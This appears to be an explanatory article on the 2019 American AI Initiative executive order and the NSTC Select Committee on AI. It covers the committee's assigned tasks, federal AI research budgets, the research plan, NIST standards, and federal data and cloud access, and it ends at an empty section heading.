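# The NSTC Select Committee on AI and the 2019 American AI Initiative Executive Order

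## The Select Committee and the tasks the order gave it, May 2018 to February 2019

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 February 2019. The directive to US federal agencies launched the American AI Initiative, a federal strategy on research funding, government data, computing, technical standards, regulation and job training. Trump chose the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a nine-month-old group of senior research officials, to coordinate the Initiative. The committee had begun as an adviser on research, but the order gave it deadlines and gave its co-chairs a say over which agencies had to act. The order assigned much of the rest of the Initiative to other offices.

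### The council and the committee

The Select Committee belongs to the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the Cabinet-level council through which the President coordinates science policy across agencies. President Bill Clinton created the NSTC in November 1993 through *Executive Order 12881*. The President chairs it. Its members include the Vice President, the secretaries of departments with large research programs, the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets, data policy and regulation. The order requires all agencies to coordinate science policy through the council and share information about their research budget requests with it. The council can recommend research budgets to OMB but cannot set them. The order provided no separate staff, so agencies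 lend the council people, office support and printing as far as they can.

Clinton also allowed the council to work through committees. During Trump's first term it had six primary committees and two special ones, one of which was the Select Committee, according to an archived White House page. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, ran the council and its committees day to day.

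Michael Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the President for technology policy, announced the Select Committee on 10 May 2018 to more than 100 officials, academics and executives at a White House summit on AI for American industry. (Later White House pages date the committee to June 2018, the month of its first meeting.) The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)'s *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) gives a financial reason for the committee. Agencies were spending billions of dollars a year on AI research, and OSTP thought they needed closer coordination to get a better return. The rest of Kratsios's speech was largely about restraint. He promised industry money for research and better access to federal data and national laboratories, and said the government would not regulate problems that did not exist.

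The committee's charter fits that outlook. Its purpose, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Charter of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, is to advise and assist the NSTC in making federal AI research more effective and productive. The charter lists five functions:

1. help agencies plan and coordinate their AI research and keep each other informed;
2. advise the NSTC on priorities that cut across agencies, including research critical to national security;
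3. encourage agency programs and partnerships that support competitiveness, growth and jobs;
4. look for ways to improve federal datasets for AI, and to open federal data and computing to outside researchers;
5. work with other NSTC committees and steer documents from the groups beneath it through NSTC clearance.

These do not include regulation, and none of them lets the committee give orders to agencies or move money between programs.

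OSTP, the NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, co-chair the committee. In 2018 the co-chairs were Kratsios, NSF director France Córdova and DARPA director Steven Walker. The other named members are the under secretaries responsible for standards and technology at Commerce, for research and engineering at Defense and for science at Energy, along with the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the spy agencies. The National Security Council, OMB and the office of the federal chief information officer also send representatives. The co-chairs can add other agencies, but the original list consists of research funders and White House offices. It leaves out the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Transportation, which were already dealing with AI in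 medical devices and driverless cars.

The public had no seat on the committee either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Organizes Secret Meeting on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that both the summit and the committee's first meeting were closed. It also complained that the summit report never mentioned fairness, transparency or accountability, and filed a Freedom of Information Act request for records of how the committee was formed. The charter does allow the committee to take ad hoc advice from private-sector groups, within the law on federal advisory committees.

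### Two working groups and two meetings

The committee's members, officials at the level of director and under secretary, were too senior to draft reports themselves. Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* says that at their first meeting, in June 2018, members discussed current projects, such as the Energy Department's new Summit supercomputer and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and then handed the detailed work to two groups.

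The Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee was already a forum for federal AI researchers when the White House reconstituted it in 2018 as the Select Committee's implementation arm. Its members were deputies and assistant directors, and its leaders came from OSTP, the NSF, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It appeared under the NSTC's Committee on Technology on the first Trump administration's organization chart, but it took its work from the Select Committee.

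On 27 June 2018 OSTP and the Select Committee approved the other group, a new AI working group within the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), the interagency program through which agencies report their AI research spending. NITRD described the group as the coordinating body for federal investment in AI research and named Henry Kautz of the NSF and Jeff Alstott of IARPA as its co-chairs. The group reports to both NITRD's subcommittee and the Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee. A national research plan had recommended such a group in October 2016, before Trump took office.

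The committee met again on 30 November 2018. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018) records a discussion of training, public comments on the 2016 research plan, and federal data and computing for researchers. The committee gave guidance to both groups. The NITRD working group was responsible for drafting a revised plan, which came out in 2019, and a method for tracking whether agencies followed it. Parts of the Initiative's research agenda were therefore already under way when Trump signed the order.

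### The order's legal force and contents

An executive order is a written instruction from the President, in this case to federal agencies. Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders* that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines executive orders, but that an order can have the force of law if it rests on a power the President holds under Article II of the Constitution or by delegation from Congress. Trump invoked "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and named no particular statute.

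The order could tell agencies what to review, publish and report, but it could not give them money. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) that an order cannot draw more from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated. Orders are also easy to undo. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement within weeks of taking office, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

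Section 10 of Trump's order, the general provisions, required agencies to carry out the order within existing law and "subject to the availability of appropriations". It left the legal powers of agency heads and OMB's role in the budget unchanged, and gave nobody a right to enforce the order in court. An agency that wanted to spend more on AI had to find the money in its budget or ask Congress for it. A university waiting for better access to federal data could not use the order to sue when a deadline passed, because following up on late work was the White House's job.

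The substance begins with five principles. The United States should:

- drive technological breakthroughs in AI;
- develop technical standards and lower the barriers to testing and deployment;
- train workers;
- build public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy;
- open foreign markets to American AI companies while keeping critical technology away from rivals.

Section 2 turns these principles into six objectives for agencies: sustained research investment, better access to federal data, models and computing, fewer barriers to the use of AI, secure technical standards, education and training, and a plan to protect the American advantage. The access objective is the main addition, since none of the principles mentions data.

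Section 9 of the order defines AI as the full extent of federal investments in AI, then lists kinds of investment, from core research to prototypes, datasets and standards. The definition is circular and gives agencies no test for deciding whether a program counts as AI.

### What section 3 gave the committee

The committee's general authority comes from the two sentences of section 3. The first provides that the Initiative "shall be coordinated through" the Select Committee. The order does not define coordination or give the committee power to approve an agency's plan, overrule its budget or penalize a missed deadline. Read with the charter, the phrase probably means that the committee would continue to convene agencies, compare their plans and give advice, but for a much wider program.

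The other sentence has more practical force. It assigns the actions to agencies that conduct foundational AI research, develop and deploy AI applications, provide educational grants, and regulate or give guidance on AI, "as determined by the co-chairs of the NSTC Select Committee". The order calls these implementing agencies. Read literally, the "and" could mean that an agency must do all of these things to qualify, which would leave few candidates, but the co-chairs would decide which agencies qualified.

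The three co-chairs, not the full committee, decided which agencies counted as implementing agencies, and two of the three ran agencies that were obvious candidates themselves. The order's six objectives applied only to implementing agencies, as did the duty to treat AI as a research priority, the duty of regulators to review their powers over AI, and the duty of grant-making agencies to favor AI in fellowship programs. Other duties applied regardless of designation. For example, the heads of all agencies had to review their data and models. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched for a public list of the designated agencies in late 2022 and found none.

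Beyond section 3, the committee or its co-chairs appear in eight specific tasks. The due dates in the table count from 11 February 2019.

| Section | Task | Partner or recipient | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Coordinate the Initiative | All agencies involved | None |
| 3 | Determine the implementing agencies (co-chairs only) | None | None |
| 5(a)(i) | Investigate barriers to access, and quality problems, in federal data and models | OMB, which leads | 90 days: 12 May 2019 |
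| 5(a)(ii) | Help update guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code | OMB, which leads | 120 days: 11 June 2019 |
| 5(c) | Report to the President on cloud computing for federally funded AI research | General Services Administration | 180 days: 10 August 2019 |
| 5(d) | Provide technical expertise on AI and the modernization of federal technology | American Technology Council | None |
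| 6(d)(ii) | Advise on the federal plan for AI standards, as needed | NIST, which leads | With the plan: 10 August 2019 |
| 7(a)(ii) | Receive agencies' plans for giving AI priority in education programs (co-chairs only) | Agencies that give educational grants | Every year |
| 7(b) | Recommend AI-related education and workforce measures | NSTC Committee on STEM Education | 90 days: 12 May 2019 |
| 7(c) | Provide technical expertise on AI and the workforce | National Council for the American Worker | None |

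Only two of these tasks, the cloud report and the recommendations on education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), required the committee to produce something of its own by a deadline. The education recommendations were to go to another NSTC committee, and the order did not require anyone to publish them. Lawrence and colleagues could not confirm from public sources that the committee ever made them. The cloud report, which the committee was to write with the government's central purchasing agency, is the only document the order required the committee itself to send to the President. OMB led the writing on data. The two expert-advice tasks apply "as appropriate", so it would be hard to say what would count as failing at them.

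### What went to other offices

The order gave other bodies the parts with the most leverage over agencies. OMB, in coordination with OSTP and the White House councils on domestic and economic policy, had 180 days to issue a memorandum telling agencies how to approach regulating AI. Regulators then had to send their compliance plans to OMB. The Select Committee had no role in either step, except that its co-chairs decided which regulators counted as implementing agencies. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, was responsible for the standards plan, and the committee was one of several parties NIST was to consult.

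The order also gave the committee no formal right to see agencies' AI spending plans, although the committee's charter concerns the coordination of research spending. Each year, research agencies had to explain how they would give AI priority and, within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, estimate what they would spend on each program. They reported this through NITRD to the directors of OMB and OSTP. The committee could presumably see the figures, since OMB and OSTP both had seats on it and the NITRD working group sat two levels below it. The heads of six departments and agencies decided whether to give AI projects time on federal supercomputers.

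The order requires no general progress report from the committee or anyone else. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House Releases American AI Initiative* (2020) records that OSTP published one anyway, on 26 February 2020. Without a required report, an outsider checking whether the Initiative was on schedule had to look for each deliverable separately, and some deliverables could lawfully stay secret.

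The clearest case is section 8, on protecting the American advantage in AI from strategic competitors. Trump signed a separate national security memorandum on that subject the same day as the order. Section 8 told the national security adviser to develop an action plan with the OSTP director and the officials who had received the memorandum. The plan was due to the President within 120 days, by 11 June 2019, and could be wholly or partly classified. Once the President approved the plan, every agency that had received the memorandum had to apply the plan to all its AI work, including work under the rest of the order. The plan could therefore have constrained the data-sharing and foreign research partnerships that other sections encouraged, but the Select Committee, which coordinated those efforts, had no formal part in writing it.

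It is not publicly known whether the plan exists. Lawrence and colleagues listed its delivery and implementation as unknown, and it may be classified. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which Trump issued in June 2026, replaces President Joe Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. It does not settle the question, because it mentions neither the 2019 memorandum nor an action plan under it. It does address the same concern, giving the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure advanced AI, including against "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another.

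## Research plans, budgets, standards and education in the first year, 2019 to 2020

The public record covers the order's work on research, standards and education more fully than its security plan. The newest part of that record is the first agency-by-agency count of what civilian agencies planned to spend on AI research. Much of the other work had begun before Trump signed the order.

### How section 4 made AI a budget priority

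Section 4 of the order, as the White House published it, fits into the normal budget cycle, in which OMB and OSTP send agencies a yearly memorandum on research priorities. It applies to implementing agencies that perform or fund research, and has four steps:

1. The agency head treats AI as a research priority, as far as this suits the agency's mission and follows the yearly memorandum.
2. The agency budgets an amount for AI research that is "appropriate for this prioritization".
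3. After the President sends the budget to Congress, the agency explains through NITRD how it will carry out the priority.
4. Within 90 days of Congress enacting its appropriations, the agency names the programs to which the priority applies and estimates what it will spend on each.

None of these steps sets a minimum for AI spending. An agency could keep its spending flat or cut it and still comply if its head thought the amount appropriate and reported it on time.

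According to White House OSTP's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the official report on the Initiative's first year, Trump first made AI a research priority in 2017. The memorandum for fiscal 2020 went out in July 2018, seven months before the order, so Section 4 of the order mainly added the duty to report.

The order does not require anyone to publish these reports. NITRD publishes totals by agency and research category and describes some of the programs without giving their cost. Outsiders therefore cannot use its tables to check the estimates for individual programs, which are the most specific information section 4 requires.

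### The first count

NITRD (2019) released the first count that September, in its yearly budget supplement for Congress. Non-defense agencies had requested $973.5 million for AI research in fiscal 2020, which began the next month. The NSF requested half of this, $487.6 million, followed by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with $202.5 million and the Energy Department's Office of Science with $119.5 million.

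The count leaves out the Defense Department, including DARPA, because their AI figures were "not publicly available". This is a large omission, since DARPA's director co-chaired the Select Committee and the same document lists DARPA and Pentagon projects among the government's key AI programs. In a speech that month, Kratsios put defense spending on AI at nearly $1 billion (Federal Budget IQ, 2019). Cornillie's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* had put it at $4 billion in March, based on the Pentagon's unclassified budget documents. Both figures cover the same period, so the fourfold gap probably comes mostly from differences in what was counted as AI.

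The order defines AI circularly, as including "the full extent of Federal investments in AI". This wording favors a broad count, but it does not help anyone decide how much of a robotics or supercomputing project is AI research.

NITRD had to write its own rules for counting AI work. It created a new category for work that is primarily about AI, which came to $654.4 million, and added $319.1 million of AI-related work that agencies had reported under its other categories. For example, research on general methods for machine vision goes in the AI category, while research on a robot that uses machine vision goes under robotics. The Office of Science's total includes $38.7 million from the category for computing infrastructure and applications.

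Agencies seem to have applied these rules differently. The NSF drew about half of its total from the other categories, while NIH reported nothing from them. For fiscal 2024, NIH reported $980 million from those categories, more than three times its spending in the AI category. NIH's research cannot have changed that much in four years, so part of the later growth in the federal total probably comes from a change in reporting.

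Cornillie also worried that agencies might be inflating their AI totals to improve their chances of funding. Section 4 strengthens that incentive because it makes AI a priority and lets agencies decide which programs qualify.

NITRD warned that its new figures could not be compared with those from any earlier year, but Federal News Network reported that the total was nearly double what the government had spent three years before.

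### Whether more money followed

The order brought no new funds, and critics thought the first budget request was too small. Experts quoted in *U.S. Looks to Boost Non-Military AI Research* (Radu, 2019) said that about $1 billion would not preserve the American lead over China. *Why we need to invest more in AI*, an opinion article in The Hill, also argued that the total was too small.

The 2020 request supports them. NITRD's AI category is the only part of the count with a 2019 figure, and the 2020 request was just 1.6 percent above that estimate. At the NSF, AI was the only category of computing research to grow. The Energy Department requested about 50 percent more for AI than in 2019. The AI request for NIH fell by 14 percent, about the same as the request for NIH as a whole. The order probably had little influence on these requests, since the budget documents came out only a month after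 Trump signed it.

In its next budget, released in February 2020, the administration proposed to double non-defense AI research spending by fiscal 2022, starting with more than $850 million for the NSF in fiscal 2021, an increase of over 70 percent. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* gives the whole non-defense request for 2021 as $1.5 billion, 54.3 percent above the 2020 request and 34.4 percent above what Congress enacted for 2020. Those percentages imply that Congress provided about $1.1 billion in 2020, some 15 percent more than Trump had requested. For defense, the White House listed $459 million for AI research at DARPA, an increase of $50 million, and $290 million for the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, up from $242 million.

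Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022* described presidents' budget requests, which are only proposals, as largely symbolic. The White House said this one resulted from the order's instruction to prioritize AI. That is plausible, since it was the first budget agencies prepared after the order.

The table shows NITRD's totals since then. The latest are from NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request*, published in May 2026.

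| Fiscal year | Type of figure | AI research, $ billion | Defense included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Request | 0.97 | No |
| 2020 | Enacted (implied) | 1.1 | No |
| 2021 | Request | 1.5 | No |
| 2024 | Actual | 3.9 | Yes |
| 2025 | Estimate | 4.2 | Yes |
| 2026 | Request | 2.8 | Yes |

Excluding the Defense Department (now the Department of War), the 2024 figure is about $3.1 billion. Excluding NIH's $980 million from other categories as well leaves about $2.1 billion, more than double the 2020 request. By this measure, non-defense AI research funding had doubled by 2024, two years after the target date. The order deserves limited credit because Congress and a different administration made most of the funding decisions in between.

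Even the funding figure for a single past year can change substantially. NITRD earlier reported just under $3 billion in enacted AI funding for 2024, about $900 million less than the actual figure it published in 2026.

The 2026 request would cut AI research funding by about a third from the 2025 estimate, and by about 40 percent at both the NSF and NIH. NITRD says this is because actual spending in high-priority areas tends to exceed requests and because agencies are looking for savings. The White House (2025) still named AI among its leading research priorities in the memorandum for fiscal 2027. Section 4 allows this because it requires agencies to prioritize AI but does not require them to spend more on it.

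Congress may not accept the cuts. It gave all five agencies covered in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* more for 2026 than the President had requested. The government pledged $5 billion for AI in science, but Kratsios, by then director of OSTP, told lawmakers in 2026 that overall research funding would fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

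NITRD's count came too late to inform the 2026 budget decisions, because the President had sent Congress his budget in May 2025 and the fiscal year was more than half over when the supplement appeared. Kratsios said in 2020 that the analysis was "extraordinarily complicated and taxing on the agencies to pull together".

### The 2019 research plan and its successors

The *National AI R&D Strategic Plan: 2019 Update*, released in June 2019, is the main research document from the Initiative's first year. Its origins are older. By the account of the White House OSTP, the administration told the Select Committee in August 2018 to refresh the national plan of 2016. The committee asked the public for comments that September, and agencies carried out a review of their own. Both supported keeping the seven existing strategies:

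- make long-term investments in AI research;
- develop effective methods for people and AI to work together;
- understand and address the ethical, legal and social implications of AI;
- make AI systems safe and secure;
- develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing;
- measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks;
- better understand what the AI research workforce needs.

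The commenters and reviewers also wanted more emphasis on working with the private sector. The 2019 plan therefore added an eighth strategy, on partnerships between the federal government and universities, companies, other outside organizations and foreign allies.

The order deserves little credit for the plan. It does not mention the plan, and the comments that shaped the plan's eighth strategy were submitted before the order was issued. Section 4 of the order tells agencies to look for outside collaborators, but this shows only that the order and the plan reflect the same thinking. The plan is better evidence of what the Select Committee could do under its original charter. The NSF's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of its 2021 budget request, credits the committee with issuing the plan.

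In *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI*, Castro (2019) welcomed the plan on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, as a way to keep federal research focused on the most important advances. But the plan set no research agenda for individual agencies, which were to follow their own missions and budgets while coordinating so that the overall portfolio matched the plan. NITRD's spending tables cannot show whether the portfolio did so, because they sort money by technical field, such as robotics, and not by the plan's eight strategies, such as making AI safe.

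In November 2019 the White House issued a progress report on AI research from 2016 to 2019, a period mostly before the order. It sorted examples of federal research by strategy and then by sector, followed by details of each agency's contributions. The Select Committee had asked for a way to track whether agencies were following the plan. The report only partly met that request, because a collection of successes can show where agencies were active but not what they neglected.

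The Biden administration updated the plan again in 2023. After Trump returned to office, OSTP asked the public in April 2025 how to rewrite that version, as recorded in NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, called for a new research plan. The new plan may still not have been published by August 2026, when Stan wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP "still owes an AI plan", which could mean this one.

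For now the Action Plan has taken over as the reference point for research budgets, and NITRD uses it to justify AI spending in its 2026 supplement. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, Kratsios summed up the plan for Congress in January 2026 as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Research planning is not one of the plan's headline priorities.

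Much of the 2019 plan remains in use in practice, however. The 2026 supplement lists six focus areas for AI research that closely match six of the eight strategies from 2019. Workforce development has moved to a separate NITRD category. The ethical, legal and social implications of AI no longer have their own heading.

### NIST's standards plan

Technical standards are agreed specifications, for example for how to test an AI system or how two systems exchange data. In the United States private bodies write most of them, and federal agencies take part as members and users. Section 6(d) gave NIST 180 days to produce a plan for this federal role. The plan had to cover:

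- the government's priority needs for AI standards;
- the standards bodies that agencies should join in order to establish or support American technical leadership;
- the opportunities for that leadership and the challenges to it.

NIST's plan is dated 9 August 2019, one day before the deadline. It advised agencies to conduct research that supports AI standards, take an active part in writing them, buy products that follow them, and adopt supportive policies, including regulation where necessary. The private sector would continue to lead standards development, and standards would remain voluntary. The plan did not create any AI standards itself.

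The order required NIST to consult the Select Committee only "as needed", and OSTP's account of the plan cites extensive public and private input without mentioning the committee. The committee could still have advised NIST without a formal document, because the head of NIST sat on it as the under secretary for standards and technology, and NIST helped lead the subcommittee beneath it.

The 2020 budget request for NIST's work in NITRD's AI category was $20.3 million, up from an estimated $12.9 million in 2019. The request went to Congress before NIST finished the plan, so the plan cannot have been the reason for the increase.

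### Fellowships and advice on education

Section 7 required implementing agencies that give educational grants to consider AI a priority in their existing fellowship and service programs, and to prefer American citizens where the law allowed. The eligible programs ranged from high school training to awards for young professors, and included direct commissions in the armed forces.

OSTP's report on the first year mentions neither the agencies' yearly plans for these programs nor the Select Committee's recommendations on STEM education. Both may still exist, since the order did not require anyone to publish them. The report describes the committee's other education task as under way, with members advising the National Council for the American Worker, a White House job-training body, on a national workforce strategy.

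As evidence that agencies had given AI priority, OSTP listed dozens of fellowships and training programs that supported students and young researchers in AI. Some clearly fit, such as the Energy Department's fellowship in computational science. Others are general programs in fields far from AI, including fellowships in marine policy and fish population dynamics. OSTP did not say how many AI students each program supported, or identify any program that had changed its selection rules because of the order. The list therefore shows that people could study AI with federal support, but they could already do so before 2019.

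The four broader workforce measures that OSTP highlighted all predated the 2019 order. They were a 2017 memorandum on computer science education, a 2017 order on apprenticeships, the creation of the National Council in July 2018 and a December 2018 STEM education strategy.

### OSTP's report on the first year

OSTP prepared the *Year One Annual Report* of February 2020. Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, and his deputy, Lynne Parker, signed the opening letter. Kratsios had been one of the Select Committee's first co-chairs, so the people reporting on the Initiative were also running it.

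Their letter lists five main achievements: record budget requests for AI research, international principles on AI, the NIST standards plan, the count of non-defense spending and a draft document on regulation. The last three carry out specific directives in the order. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the international principles in May 2019 with American support. The principles fit the order's general aims but were not among its directives.

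OSTP counted some earlier actions as progress on the American AI Initiative, which began in February 2019. Its timeline of actions "to Advance the American AI Initiative" includes the White House summit of May 2018 and the budget memorandum of July 2018. Its examples of removing barriers to AI include a drone program from 2017 and a medical device approved in April 2018. In *American AI Initiative Year One Report Released*, Kautz told researchers that many of the milestones reflected work supported by his NSF division. Such research usually takes years, so some of it had probably started well before the order.

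The report does not compare results with the order's deadlines. It dates OMB's request for public comments on federal data to July 2019 but does not mention that the request was due in May. It describes the draft regulation memorandum of January 2020 but not that the final version had been due the previous August. It says agencies are "exploring" the obstacles to cloud computing but leaves out the Select Committee's report to the President on the subject, due by 10 August 2019. It also omits the action plan on protecting American AI, due in June 2019, though officials may have classified it.

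## Federal data and cloud computing for AI research, 2019 to 2022

The late data request and the missing cloud report both fall under section 5 of the order, which aimed to give AI researchers, especially those outside government, more access to federal data and computing resources. Machine learning requires data and computers, and the government has plenty of both, from weather records and genetic databases to some of the world's largest supercomputers.

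### Five steps for federal data

In the White House text, section 5(a) applies to all agencies. Its main steps are:

1. Agency heads review their data and models for ways to open them to outside AI researchers, while protecting security, privacy and confidentiality.
2. By 12 May 2019, OMB asks the public which federal data and models need better access or quality.
3. By the same date, OMB and the Select Committee investigate the barriers that researchers face.
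4. By 11 June 2019, OMB updates its guidance on the inventories in which agencies list their datasets and source code.
5. By 10 August 2019, agencies consider how to improve the data that researchers have named as priorities, and what resources this would take.

The last step required agencies only to "consider" improvements. An agency that studied a dataset and then left it alone had complied.

Agencies also had to involve their privacy officials and the heads of federal statistical offices when choosing data to open. They were to check whether datasets that are harmless separately could reveal sensitive information when combined.

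### What OMB asked and what it heard

OMB published its request to the public on 10 July 2019, 59 days late. In *Identifying Priority Access or Quality Improvements for Federal Data and Models* (2019), OMB conceded that the datasets already on data.gov, the government's public catalog, might not suit AI research. It asked about restricted data, data closed to the public altogether, and public data with technical problems, such as files too big to download. It also asked what federal grants and contracts should say about data ownership, and which research would benefit from pre-trained models, which researchers can adapt to new tasks instead of starting from scratch.

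Kratsios said that releasing federal data and models was critical to AI research, but that the administration also had to protect privacy and civil liberties (Nextgov, 2019).

The timing made the request for comments less useful. Comments closed on 9 August, one day before the deadline for agencies to consider improvements to the data that researchers wanted. The deadline for the inventory guidance had passed a month before OMB asked its questions.

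One response came from the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had welcomed the 2019 research plan. Its *Comments to OMB on Federal Data and Models for AI R&D* (2019) urged OMB to set up a lasting, "demand-driven" framework, guided by users' needs. A single 30-day request could not do that, because researchers' needs change with their methods.

The White House OSTP's first-year report listed barriers in the format, quality and scale of the data, the difficulty of finding and using them, and how agencies had trained and validated their models. It also listed governance issues, including privacy, security, intellectual property and provenance (the record of where data came from). Most of these problems already appear in the order or in OMB's questions, so it is hard to tell what the investigation added. OSTP did not say which barriers the public had raised or which datasets people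 had requested.

It did give one example of work in progress. The NSF and the Federal Highway Administration were researching privacy techniques that would let people use a large highway research dataset remotely.

### The inventory guidance

The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* summarizes the current rules for data inventories. Each entry must describe the dataset, define its variables and state what access people can have. Agencies generally must publish their inventories, but they may redact parts, and listing a dataset does not require them to release it.

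OMB seems to have missed the June 2019 deadline for new guidance by a wide margin. The task became part of the Federal Data Strategy, a ten-year program for managing government data that OMB established in 2019. Action 8 of the Federal Data Strategy's *2020 Action Plan* takes up the order's data work and sets three milestones:

- by 29 February 2020, OMB identifies barriers to access and limits on quality;
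- by 31 December 2020, OMB provides technical formats for the inventories;
- by 31 December 2020, agencies' chief data officers run a pilot to show how to improve access to data useful for AI.

OMB was to consult the Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee on its two milestones, whereas the order had named the Select Committee itself.

The February milestone was easy to meet, because it required only that the public request be completed, and the request had closed the previous August. The inventory formats mattered more, but the plan leaves them for later, even though it describes the updated guidance in the present tense, as if agencies already had it. Under the version that the Federal Data Strategy team revised during the pandemic, agencies did not have to make their inventories conform until 90 days after OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA) issued guidance on standard metadata,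 the descriptions attached to each dataset. Agencies' open data plans, which were to cover data for AI research, also had to wait for OMB. Meanwhile, the team extended several deadlines and told agencies to put COVID-19 data first.

The final plan gives target dates but no results, so it does not show whether OMB delivered the formats or whether the pilot took place. OMB did issue broad guidance on open data in January 2025, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, more than five years after the order's deadline. The guidance carried out a law that Congress had passed before Trump signed the order, so OMB would probably have had to write it anyway.

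### Supercomputer time

Researchers usually compete for time on federal supercomputers, but managers keep some of it to assign at their discretion. Section 5(b) directed the secretaries of Defense, Commerce, Energy, and Health and Human Services, along with the heads of NASA and the NSF, to favor AI when allocating time. They could give AI projects more of the discretionary time and reserves, or use any other suitable method. The directive had no deadline, target, or reporting requirement.

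The White House OSTP wrote in February 2020 that agencies were following the directive. It gave the example of a partnership in which the Energy Department let the National Cancer Institute use its largest computers to develop AI for cancer research. OSTP did not say how many computing hours the project received or whether AI's share of computer time had grown. Without a figure from before the order, nobody outside the agencies can tell whether the directive changed anything.

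### The cloud report

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Select Committee's report on cloud computing under section 5(c) was due on 10 August 2019. The committee published it 465 days late, on 17 November 2020, as the National Science and Technology Council's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020).

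There is no sign that an earlier version reached the President. In his covering letter to Trump, Kratsios presented the report as the response to the order and mentioned no earlier version. The report also cites documents from as late as May 2020, so this text cannot have been finished by the deadline. The committee may still have submitted an earlier draft privately, since the order required it to submit a report but not to publish it.

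The committee saw clear advantages in the cloud. A researcher can rent a machine much faster than a university can buy and install one, and the cloud company keeps the hardware up to date. The obstacles it found were mostly administrative. Researchers gained access in different ways, each company's system worked differently, and there was little training material for scientists. The committee made four recommendations:

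1. Agencies that support AI research should run pilot projects on commercial clouds and share the results.
2. A task force should determine what skills researchers need to use the cloud and how to teach them, and publish its findings within 180 days.
3. A task force should study how researchers could reach several clouds with a single login, with permissions that depend on the person and the data.
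4. A task force should publish best practices for AI software that runs on any company's cloud without changes.

The Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee was to set up all three task forces within 90 days, by 15 February 2021. Trump left office on 20 January, so the Biden administration would have to do most of the work.

The pilot projects were already under way:

| Agency | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
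| Defense Department | Joint Common Foundation | Give military AI developers shared data, code and tools |
| Transportation Department | Secure Data Commons | Let researchers analyze transportation data securely |
| NASA | Several projects | Store satellite data and test commercial clouds for AI research |
| NIH | STRIDES and AIBLE | Give biomedical researchers cloud services and datasets |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Big Data Program | Put public environmental data on commercial clouds |
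| NSF | Cloud access program | Give computer scientists cloud accounts, training and advice |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Data Commons | Work out the rules, technology and cost of sharing its data with researchers |

The collection provides uneven evidence about cloud computing for AI. NOAA's program mainly distributes data, and the veterans' project was estimating the cost of a system that would run partly on the department's own computers.

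### How one pilot reached researchers

The NSF's program comes closest to the aim of section 5(c), but it began before the order. In 2018 the NSF asked for proposals to improve computer scientists' access to commercial clouds. By February 2020 it had funded an organization to act as a go-between, and the resulting service is called CloudBank.

CloudBank partners with cloud companies so that universities do not have to deal with each one separately. It helps the NSF divide cloud resources among NSF-funded research projects. It also manages each project's accounts, trains the researchers and advises them on using the cloud. The NSF started with its computer science directorate and by November 2020 was extending the service to other fields.

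The order therefore did not create CloudBank. The committee contributed by presenting it as an example for other agencies and asking for a record of the lessons learned from it.

### Overhead and a national research cloud

The committee also raised a problem with how universities charge grants for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. Universities cover these costs by adding a percentage to many grant expenses. Federal rules generally exempt major equipment from this charge but not services such as cloud computing. At a rate of 50 percent, $100,000 of cloud time would cost a grant $150,000, while a $100,000 server would cost it $100,000. A researcher could therefore have good reason to buy a server even when renting made more sense.

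The committee wanted to "level the playing field" but made no formal recommendation. It noted that a 2018 appropriations law barred some agencies from changing their indirect cost rates, and said the matter deserved more discussion if Congress allowed more flexibility.

The committee was similarly cautious about a National Research Cloud, a shared computing service for AI research and education that John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had proposed in 2020. It suggested that the pilots could help show whether the idea was feasible. It also asked the subcommittee to plan an evaluation of federal spending on commercial clouds, covering who used them, what research they made possible and how much agencies saved on their own computers.

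### What happened to the task forces

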